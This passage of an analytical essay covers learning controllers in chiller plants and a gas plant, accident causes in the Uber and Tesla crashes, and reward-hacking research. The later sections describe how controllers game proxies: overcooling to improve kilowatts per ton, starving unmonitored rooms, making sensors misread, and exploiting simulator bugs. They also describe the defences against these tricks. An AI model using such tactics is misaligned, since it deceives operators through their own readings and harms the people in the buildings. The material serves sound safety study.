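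The 40% figure for the recommendations and the 30% figure for direct control don't show which worked better, because they use different measures and different comparisons. Direct control was measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling and compared with the historical baseline. Gamble and Gao reported a 12% improvement when direct control began, rising to around 30% after nine months, and credited the rise to more training data. Dividing by the amount of cooling corrects for changes in the heat from the servers but not for the weather, since a ton of cooling usually takes less energy on a cold day. A comparison with past performance may also include the effects of other changes to the plant.

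Nor does the drop measure the cost of caution, although there was one. Gamble and Gao say that they deliberately restricted the controller to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and accepted smaller savings in return. If $A'$ is the restricted set of actions, $A$ is the full set and $E(a)$ is the energy that action $a$ uses, then

$$\min_{a \in A'} E(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} E(a),$$

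because the best action in the full set may lie outside the restricted one. Gamble and Gao did not put a number on the lost savings. They did plan to widen the range as the technology matured, in order to save more. This complicates the engineers' argument, which treats the limits as fixed. In practice, every limit that costs energy gives someone a reason to relax it, and a long period without accidents makes relaxing it look safe.

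### Whether it was reinforcement learning, and what remains of it

Rawat counts the trials by Luo and colleagues as reinforcement learning in the field, but does not count Google's system as confirmed without a public primary source showing that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, provide some evidence that it did, since they describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The boundary between the two methods is unclear in any case. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, uses a model-predictive controller that adjusts fan speeds and water valves as its example of data-centre cooling.

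Whether a controller tries uncertain actions to learn from them matters more for safety than its label. The controller in the later chiller trials sometimes did this. Google's controller discarded low-confidence actions, so its record is probably better evidence about limits and backups than about safe exploration.

It is unclear how much of the system described in 2018 Google still uses. Data Centre Magazine describes it in the present tense but relies on the figures from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. Data centres may also be an unusually easy case. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand is relatively stable in a Google data centre but can change often in a commercial building as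 people come and go.

### The Fadhili gas plant

A more recent deployment involves greater hazards. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning controllers were running part of the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They control the acid gas removal unit, where an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive these gases off, so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa developed the controllers' algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The company says that they control the process "directly and autonomously", so they do more than recommend settings.

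Yokogawa built a simulator and trained the controllers in it, rather than letting them learn from scratch on the live plant. It also evaluated their reliability. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, these tests covered a wide range of disturbances and how the controllers behaved near their limits. Yokogawa then introduced the controllers in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system and left the safety and interlock functions intact.

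This design removes much of the danger of early exploration if the simulator resembles the plant closely enough. It also moves some of the risk into the simulator, because the controllers cannot learn from disturbances that the engineers left out. Yokogawa itself defines this kind of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

Yokogawa gave the same algorithm much less authority in a Japanese brewery, where instruments could not measure everything that mattered. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes how the algorithm used a simulation to work out a temperature schedule for fermenting a craft beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule, set the temperatures by hand and checked the beer by tasting it. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all the quality criteria. Nobody can make a comparable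 check on a gas plant every few minutes, so Fadhili has to rely much more on its instruments.

The companies reported that, in initial results, Fadhili used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that the process was more stable and needed far fewer manual interventions by operators. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live and Control Global repeat the numbers without adding independent measurements. Waters's *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, which covers the company's exhibit at a 2026 energy conference, gives no update on Fadhili. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), which is favourable to Aramco, says the company lets its AI agents act autonomously within guardrails and keeps a human in the loop.

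Yokogawa's announcement doesn't state the baseline or the length of the test, so the savings are hard to compare with Google's. It also gives no figure for the purity of the treated gas, even though the unit's purpose is to purify the gas. The plant presumably measures purity and treats it as a limit, in which case using less amine and steam is a real gain. The fall in manual interventions is harder to interpret. It may mean the process needs less correction, but it also gives operators less practice at taking over, which is one of the safeguards the engineers' argument relies on.

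## The case that accidents come from organisations more than from objectives

On a third view, many accidents have less to do with what designers told a controller to do or avoid than with how people run the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares part of the 2016 list with real failures. It concludes that investigators hardly ever blame a technical malfunction, and that the problem is usually how users, managers and others interact with the system.

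### Testing the categories on real failures

Raji and Dobbe looked at three of the five problems. For scalable oversight, they discussed Watson, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented IBM from getting patient records, so Watson relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. A trial of a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, although only four of its 55 patients had the disease, and Watson could not adapt. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted Watson with real patients.

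On negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe argued that a company may know about a harm and accept it. In their example, Netflix exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. They doubt that Netflix would have compromised without a law protecting such records. This is a fair objection to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which covers only unintended harm.

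They drew three lessons. Researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, from specifying a task to maintaining the finished system, because safety problems are often most pronounced and easiest to address there. They should check their categories against real cases, since researchers who rely on theory alone can misjudge how engineers and users behave. The people a system affects should have a real way to object and should help decide what counts as safe, so that the decision isn't left to a few developers.

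The sample is small, and Raji and Dobbe chose each case to fit a category. They left out reward hacking and distributional shift, although Watson's trouble with the new drug looks a lot like the latter. They report that IBM's genomics product did better because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded. Plant engineers say something similar about energy meters. Their best evidence is two fatal car crashes, which Raji and Dobbe placed under safe exploration because both companies used cars on public roads to collect data for improving their software.

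### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat of the car, a modified Volvo, to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

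| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
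| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object.

Uber had built in the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. If the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limit, it slowed the car only gradually, because the designers had ruled out hard braking when it would only soften an impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving, because the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake unit could not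 prioritise between commands from two systems.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the driving time, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

Uber could have spotted this habit in its camera recordings, but supervisors rarely looked at them, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations did that job as well, despite having no experience in safety management.

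Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. Yet the software's design did not reflect this knowledge.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe wrongly write that the NTSB declared safety culture to be the official cause. The actual finding supports their argument less because it puts the operator first and the company second,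 though the contributing factors do explain how she could watch television at work without anyone stopping her.

### Williston, 2016

The other crash involved a customer's Tesla. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S travelling at 74 mph ran under a semitrailer turning left across its path, and the car's driver died. He was using Autopilot, which steered within the lane and controlled the speed but required him to keep watching the road.

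The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing the car's path. This is a simpler explanation than McAllister and colleagues' description of the software in this crash as mistaking the trailer for bright sky. The car's data contained no sign that the system had detected the truck, and it neither braked nor sounded a collision warning. Other manufacturers' emergency braking had the same limitation, and the US road safety regulator concluded that Tesla's system had no defect.

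Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and followed six of them with a chime, but he always responded before the second, louder chime. He did nothing to control the car in the last 1 minute 51 seconds, although the truck could have been in view for up to 10 seconds.

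Tesla used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for attention. The NTSB called this a poor substitute, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that automatic steering was only for highways with entry and exit ramps. The car's map data identified these roads, and Tesla used the data to limit Autopilot's speed, but drivers could still turn Autopilot on elsewhere.

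The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla had warned against. Raji and Dobbe leave out the truck driver, which makes the crash look more like a pure failure of supervision than it was.

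Tesla then shortened some of the delays before a warning and made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. It did not follow the NTSB's recommendation to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot on hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway from a farm's private driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020). The recommended restriction would probably have kept Autopilot off there, because vehicles could enter the highway from driveways as well as ramps.

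### Leveson's model of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known theory behind this view in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Traditional models describe an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson argued that accidents can also happen when every component works as intended. In her model, safety is a control problem, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so.

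This enforcement involves every level from legislators and regulators through company managers to operators and automatic controllers. Each level imposes limits on the one below and needs feedback on whether those limits are working, much like the loops in a chiller plant. Every person and machine in this structure acts on a model of what is happening below, and accidents often occur because that model is wrong.

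All three levels had a wrong model in Tempe. The software predicted that the woman would not enter the car's path. The operator apparently assumed the car could cope. The managers assumed operators obeyed the phone rule, and rarely looked at the recordings, from which they would have learned otherwise.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis looks for possible harms before a system operates by examining each command in the control structure. Analysts ask what happens if nobody gives the command, if someone gives it when it is unsafe, or if it comes too early, comes too late, stops too soon or lasts too long. Uber could have asked these questions about the brakes and about a manager's decision to remove the second operator.

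Dobbe later applied this work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws seven lessons from Leveson. He argues that designers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone. A hazard analysis also has to cover how people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions govern it.

### A drifting sensor in a hospital

Suppose a learning controller runs a hospital's chiller plant and the pipe sensor drifts, so the water is at 47°F when the reading is at the 45°F limit. On humid days the operating theatres become damp.

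An engineer might call this a bad sensor and install a second one. An analyst using Leveson's model would also ask why nobody noticed. Perhaps the facilities manager saw the energy bill fall and halved calibration visits to save more money. Perhaps the nurses reported the damp to a help desk that never contacts the plant's operators, while the team maintaining the controller saw only good energy figures. The software still contained the 45°F limit, but nobody was making sure the temperature in the pipe stayed within it.

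The second sensor is cheap and would catch this fault. Better reporting would also catch faults unrelated to that sensor, such as a blocked air duct. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, the industrial risk consultant Koelemij (2026) recommends measures of this kind, including a clear owner for AI-supported decisions, formal control of changes to models and data sources, and repeated validation. Koelemij notes that a model that passed its tests may stop being valid when the equipment, data or business objectives change.

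### Why the technical faults still matter

Technical faults still matter when an accident has organisational causes. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from six months later, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its disabled braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors. But the British group Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard Volvo, which either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly. Better technology would therefore probably have saved the woman's life, even with the same managers and distracted operator.

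Technical categories also help engineers decide what to test. Someone worried about distributional shift can push a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, and see whether the car stops. A safety culture is much harder to test, and easy to call inadequate after someone has died. Auditors can check parts of it, such as how often supervisors review recordings, but a programmer won't learn from those checks to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

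In Tempe, better software, the factory brakes or an attentive operator would probably have been enough, so asking which one was *the* cause doesn't make much sense. What favours the organisational view is that one company was responsible for weaknesses in all three. Suppose that three safeguards each fail in one emergency out of ten, independently of one another. All three then fail together with probability

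$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

If managers switch one off and supervise another so badly that it fails half the time, the probability becomes

$$1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05,$$

which is fifty times higher with exactly the same software. The two crashes therefore support looking at organisations as well as technology. They don't establish that organisations matter more.

### Authority over hazardous units

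Process-safety specialists tend to combine the two approaches. Koelemij argues that risk depends on what an AI system is authorised to change as well as how capable it is. The ability to change a reactor's setpoints might make a program dangerous even when its understanding of the reactor does not. Advice carries some risk too, because it influences what operators do.

Process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, and ask whether the plant will stay safe when that happens. Koelemij therefore accepts AI as an optimiser but not as the final protection. He argues that it should not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings (the readings at which equipment shuts down), or bypass independent safeguards. He also warns that a manipulated system could use up the plant's safety margin through a series of small, plausible changes, though Sutton's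 hypothetical refinery controller used up its margin without any attacker.

Independent safeguards still have to suit the plant. Rathwell's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor that engineers automated around 1980. If the automatic control failed, operators could not adjust the pressure fast enough to prevent a violent release, which was known to break windows a mile away. But a simple "kill switch", which some AI company leaders want to require as a minimum for all AI systems, would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The engineers instead programmed automatic sequences that detected the state of the plant and then reduced, held or resumed the circulation.

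Rathwell, an automation engineer with more than 40 years of experience, concludes that the real risk is a failure to apply this sort of knowledge, rather than the errors an AI system may make. He considers government regulation of AI in plants too slow to be practical, and unnecessary because industry already knows how to manage complex control systems. His examples are projects he led that ended well. They are good evidence that experienced engineers can handle unfamiliar technology, but companies don't always employ such people. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but lacked people with a background in safety management. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a testing permit.

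## Reward hacking when the target is an instrument reading

An accurate energy meter can still be a poor guide to what the operator wants. The engineers' case for measurable targets depends on the controller being unable to improve the reading much without also improving the plant. That condition fails if the target is a ratio or other proxy that can improve while conditions in the building get worse, or if the controller finds actions that make a sensor give false readings. A controller trained in a simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

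### A ratio that rewards overcooling

Kilowatts per ton of cooling is a common measure of efficiency, and Gamble and Gao used it to report Google's savings. Suppose a plant uses 600 kW to deliver the 1,000 tons a building needs, or 0.60 kW per ton. A controller rewarded for lowering this ratio then overcools the building, using 660 kW to deliver 1,200 tons. The ratio falls to 0.55, an improvement of about 8%, but the plant uses 10% more power and the people inside are cold.

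Every instrument in this example is accurate. The trick works because the extra 200 tons take only 60 kW, or 0.30 kW per ton, which is half the average. If the plant uses $E$ kilowatts to deliver $Q$ tons, then

$$\frac{d}{dQ}\left(\frac{E}{Q}\right) = \frac{1}{Q}\left(\frac{dE}{dQ} - \frac{E}{Q}\right),$$

so the ratio falls whenever the next ton takes less power than the average ton. Plants are often in this position at low loads, because some pumps and fans draw about the same power however much cooling they deliver. If the building's heaters come on to keep people warm, the controller has even more heat to remove and the ratio may fall further.

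PUE has a similar weakness, because the fans inside the servers count as computing equipment. The data centre in the earlier example had a PUE of 1.12, with 12 units of overhead for every 100 of computing. If a controller let the room warm up, the cooling might use one unit less and the servers' fans two units more. The PUE would then improve to 113/102, or about 1.11, although total energy use would rise from 112 units to 113.

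Rewarding low total energy removes both tricks, but then the comfort limit and its thermometers have to stop the controller from cooling too little. If no thermometer may read above 24°C but the rooms at the far end of the pipes have no thermometers, the controller can save energy by slowing the pumps, which tends to starve those rooms of chilled water first. Every reading stays within the limit while the far rooms get too hot. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the general point that limits shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good set of limits.

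An engineer could fix this by adding a few thermometers, and anyone experienced with chillers would probably foresee the problem with kilowatts per ton. It is less obvious whether a designer can ever find a measurable target that is completely safe to optimise.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a mathematical form. They compare a true reward, which stands for what the designer really wants, with the proxy that the system optimises. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the system could choose between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

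$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if one policy scores better on it than another policy that the designer prefers. In the chiller example, let $\pi$ be normal operation and $\pi'$ be overcooling. Kilowatts per ton is hackable because $\pi'$ scores better on it, even though the operator prefers $\pi$.

A reward can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worse for the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, an omission is safe if the omitted things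 together matter less than any single thing the reward includes. A reward for saving energy, with no other limits, fails this test badly, because comfort, dry air and equipment life surely matter more than the electricity bill.

The main theorem is much stricter. If a system may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof is simplest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and then commit to a plan. If a mixture chooses the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise, its score rises smoothly under both rewards as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same proxy score as the mixture with $\lambda=\alpha$ and the same true reward as the mixture with $\lambda=\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$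 differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps because a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, though the energy meter reading may not be one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit which policies a system can choose or how hard it optimises. Plant engineers already restrict the choice of policies with fixed ranges and limits, so the theorem partly supports their approach.

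The definition is also very strict, as its inventors admit. It counts a disagreement between two policies even if the loss is tiny or no learning program would ever find the worse policy. They wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. We therefore need experiments to find out when a hackable reward leads to actual hacking.

### Traffic and insulin

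Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments of this kind. They trained controllers on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose and the Atari game Riverraid. They scored the controllers on a true reward they had not used in training.

In one traffic simulation, the controller drove a car that had to merge onto a highway among cars with simulated human drivers. The true reward favored short commutes, but the controller was trained on a proxy, average speed. Controllers with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Controllers with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

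The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Testing a slightly smaller network would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also found that letting the controller adjust the cars' acceleration in finer steps lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. Restricting a plant's controller to coarse setpoints may therefore be a simple precaution, although the evidence comes only from simulated cars.

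Hacking occurred even where the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. An engineer might check a plant's target against past records, but even if the ratio and the electricity bill fell together over a year, that wouldn't show that the ratio is safe once a controller starts optimising it. Pan and colleagues chose their proxies to be flawed, though, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often a competent engineer's target would fail.

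In the glucose experiment, the controller read a simulated diabetic patient's glucose level every five minutes and decided how much insulin to give. The proxy was health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who could not easily afford it. Larger networks lowered the risk further, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after subtracting the savings from avoided emergency visits at $1,350 each. Many patients would still consider this a success because their health risk fell. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. Whether a controller is reward hacking therefore depends on whose goal defines the true reward. The finance department and the tenants of a building might disagree about this in the same way.

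### Staying close to the old rules

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more practical definition, which compares the controller with a base policy. In a plant, the natural base policy is the old list of rules. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. The overcooling controller is hacking by this definition because it uses 60 kW more than the old rules to do a worse job. A controller that saves 5% when it could have saved 10% is mediocre but isn't hacking.

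This definition also suggests why the correlation breaks. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so ordinary traffic gives no information about what average speed means when someone does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a controller for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy. It maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

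Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\mu$ describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The $\chi^2$ term grows as the controller's $\mu$ departs from the base policy's. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the proxy's usual spread $\sigma$ and on its correlation $r$ with the true reward. A correlation of 0.8 gives a weight of $0.6\sigma$, and one of 0.95 gives about $0.31\sigma$, so the controller can depart further from the base policy when the proxy is better.

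The penalty covers situations as well as actions because small changes can add up. If a glucose controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, each dose is almost the same as the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A chiller setpoint half a degree too high could leave a building damp after a week.

The table gives the true reward, in thousands, that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in two of the settings. Values closer to zero are better.

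| Controller | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In both settings, adding the penalty changed a disastrous result into an improvement on the base policy. But these results use the best of several penalty weights, and choosing the best one requires knowing the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ has the same problem. A plant team would have to guess $r$, because it is the correlation with a reward that nobody can fully measure.

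Later work tried to handle a poor guess. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the controller against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar to the earlier method's, but when $\sigma$ is 1, its weight relative to the proxy is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ instead of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For a weak proxy with $r=0.3$, the weight is about 3.2 instead of 0.95, so the controller stays much closer to the base policy. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulated environments.

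A controller that stays close to the old rules may miss the best strategy, because the old rules may never have used it. Google's operators were impressed because their controller did something unfamiliar in winter. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty weight would rank the best policy above both a cautious one and a hacking one. In a small puzzle with rocks and diamonds, no such weight existed in any of ten runs. In another puzzle, one existed in 40 to 100% of runs, depending on the details.

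Another approach is to repair the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a controller on a flawed reward. Someone then compares its runs with those of a reference policy and says which are better. The program learns a correction from these answers, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated, and the cycle repeats. This needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method would suit a plant, since an operator could compare the logs of two weeks. But the answers in the experiments came from a simulated person who knew the true reward, whereas a real operator can only judge what appears in the logs.

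### Actions that make a sensor misread

Sensors drift as they age, but a controller's actions can also make their readings wrong. For instance, a thermometer in a water pipe measures the temperature of the water coming back from a set of rooms only while that water is moving. If the controller shuts off the flow, the thermometer measures the water standing in the pipe, and the reading may stay low while the rooms warm up.

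Let $x(a)$ be the true temperature after action $a$ and $b(a)$ the error that the action causes, so that the thermometer shows $x(a)+b(a)$. If $b$ is the same for every action, it doesn't change which action gives the lowest reading. Suppose one action cools the rooms to 22°C with no error, while another leaves them at 25°C and makes the thermometer read four degrees low. The thermometer reads 21°C after the second action, so a controller whose target is a low reading will choose it. The controller can't distinguish this from real cooling using the readings alone.

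Opryshko and colleagues built errors of this kind into two simulated walking robots. The first, Ant, has four legs and earns most of its normal reward by moving forward. A real legged robot can estimate its motion with accelerometers. If its feet strike the ground too hard, the accelerometers may saturate (hit the top of their range), and the robot then overestimates its speed. The researchers modelled this error as a bonus of 10 times the total contact force, added to the reward whenever that force exceeds 400 and the forward speed exceeds 3.5, in the simulator's units. Taken literally, the bonus is at least 4,000 points in a single time step, compared with a few points for running at that speed.

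The other robot, HalfCheetah, is a two-legged runner with a modelled optical-flow sensor. The sensor estimates speed from the apparent motion of the ground and overestimates it when too close to the ground. If the robot's front tip drops below a height of −0.23 while its speed is above 6, the robot earns one extra point for each millimetre the tip is below zero. With heights in metres, this is at least 230 points per step.

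The true score left out both bonuses, and the controllers never received it. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, hacked its reward on both robots, and its true performance was worse than that of a version that learned from the true score. Opryshko and colleagues show the loss in learning curves but don't give a number. They suggest that optimizing for hard footfalls kept Ant from learning a stable way to run.

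The experiments are good evidence that a standard algorithm can find a fault that random movements would rarely trigger. However, the researchers chose the size of the bonus and added it directly to the reward instead of simulating the sensor. A saturated accelerometer on a real robot might inflate the measured speed by much less, which would make the incentive to stamp much weaker.

Their defence checks surprising experiences before the controller learns from them. When the reward for an action differs enough from the prediction of the controller's reward model, the program trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the reward model as it stood before. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. On both robots this did about as well as learning from the true score,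 but training took 3.0 times as long for Ant and 4.2 times as long for HalfCheetah.

This defence would be hard to use on a plant. The program scored the robots' copies with the simulator's exact physics and reset the robot after each rejection. A plant team has no exact physics model and can't reset an occupied building. The defence also needs early data that contain no hacking, and it fails if the reward model already rewards the wrong thing. It would therefore not stop a controller from overcooling, since the model could learn from any ordinary week's data that more cooling improves the ratio.

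### Errors in a simulator

A simulator like the one Yokogawa used to train its gas-plant controllers contains errors, and an optimiser tends to find the ones that raise its reward. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded controllers for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated cheetah robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

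Even a model without bugs can mislead a controller that compares many options. The controller in the trials by Luo and colleagues scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at a time. Suppose that all of them would really use the same energy, and that the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of $N$ predictions is then too low by roughly

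$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For 100,000 actions this gives $4.8\sigma$, and a more exact calculation gives about $4.4\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2% of energy use, the winning action appears to save almost 9% although it saves nothing. In practice the overestimate should be smaller, because a model tends to make similar errors about similar actions. It still grows with the number of options, so a more thorough search makes the winner's predicted saving less reliable.

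Opryshko and colleagues tested a simpler defence, in which they stopped updating the reward model after early training. This worked about as well as learning from the true score in five of seven tasks. But in one extreme case, a run with the Ant robot, the controller exploited the frozen model's errors. Its predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

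Engineers can detect this kind of hacking fairly quickly in a real plant, because they can compare predicted and metered energy from the first day and the predicted saving never appears. The danger is damage to the equipment in the meantime. A controller trained in a simulator that leaves out freezing could learn to send very little water through a chiller. On the real machine, the flow switch should then stop the compressor, which is a good reason to leave interlocks unchanged when installing a controller trained in simulation.

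### Cases on real equipment

All these experiments took place in simulation, and there are few documented cases on real equipment. Researchers keep citing one from 2002, in which the evolved circuit picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. The closest case in a plant is the chiller controller that exploited a 2°F disagreement between two sensors, though the saving was probably real. In the Williston crash, the driver kept satisfying Tesla's measure of attention by touching the wheel, but that was a person gaming the sensor.

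Liu and colleagues call reward hacking "alarmingly common in real-world deployments", but the studies they cite for this are weak evidence about machinery. Those studies mostly concern areas such as health care and recommendation systems, where the target is usually a much looser proxy for the purpose than an energy meter reading is.

The shortage of cases only weakly supports the engineers' view. Engineers may be choosing good targets, or limits and interlocks may be catching hacks early, or companies may be as quiet about early failures as Lehman's roboticists were. A hack that only makes a plant slightly worse might go unnoticed for years, because the operator would judge the plant mainly by the reading the controller optimizes.

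### Separate meters, several measures and a hidden score

Separate metering, the natural defence against actions that make a sensor misread, means measuring the same quantity with a second instrument that the controller neither reads nor affects. The second instrument should work on a different principle or sit in a different place, so that one action can't make both misread. A chiller plant's readings can also be checked against each other, because the heat leaving through the cooling tower has to equal the heat from the building plus the compressor's power. If the chilled-water meters show 1,200 tons but the tower measurements show only enough heat for 1,000, at least one instrument is wrong. Separate metering doesn't help when the target itself is badly chosen. In the overcooling example, a second set of meters would also show 0.55 kW per ton.

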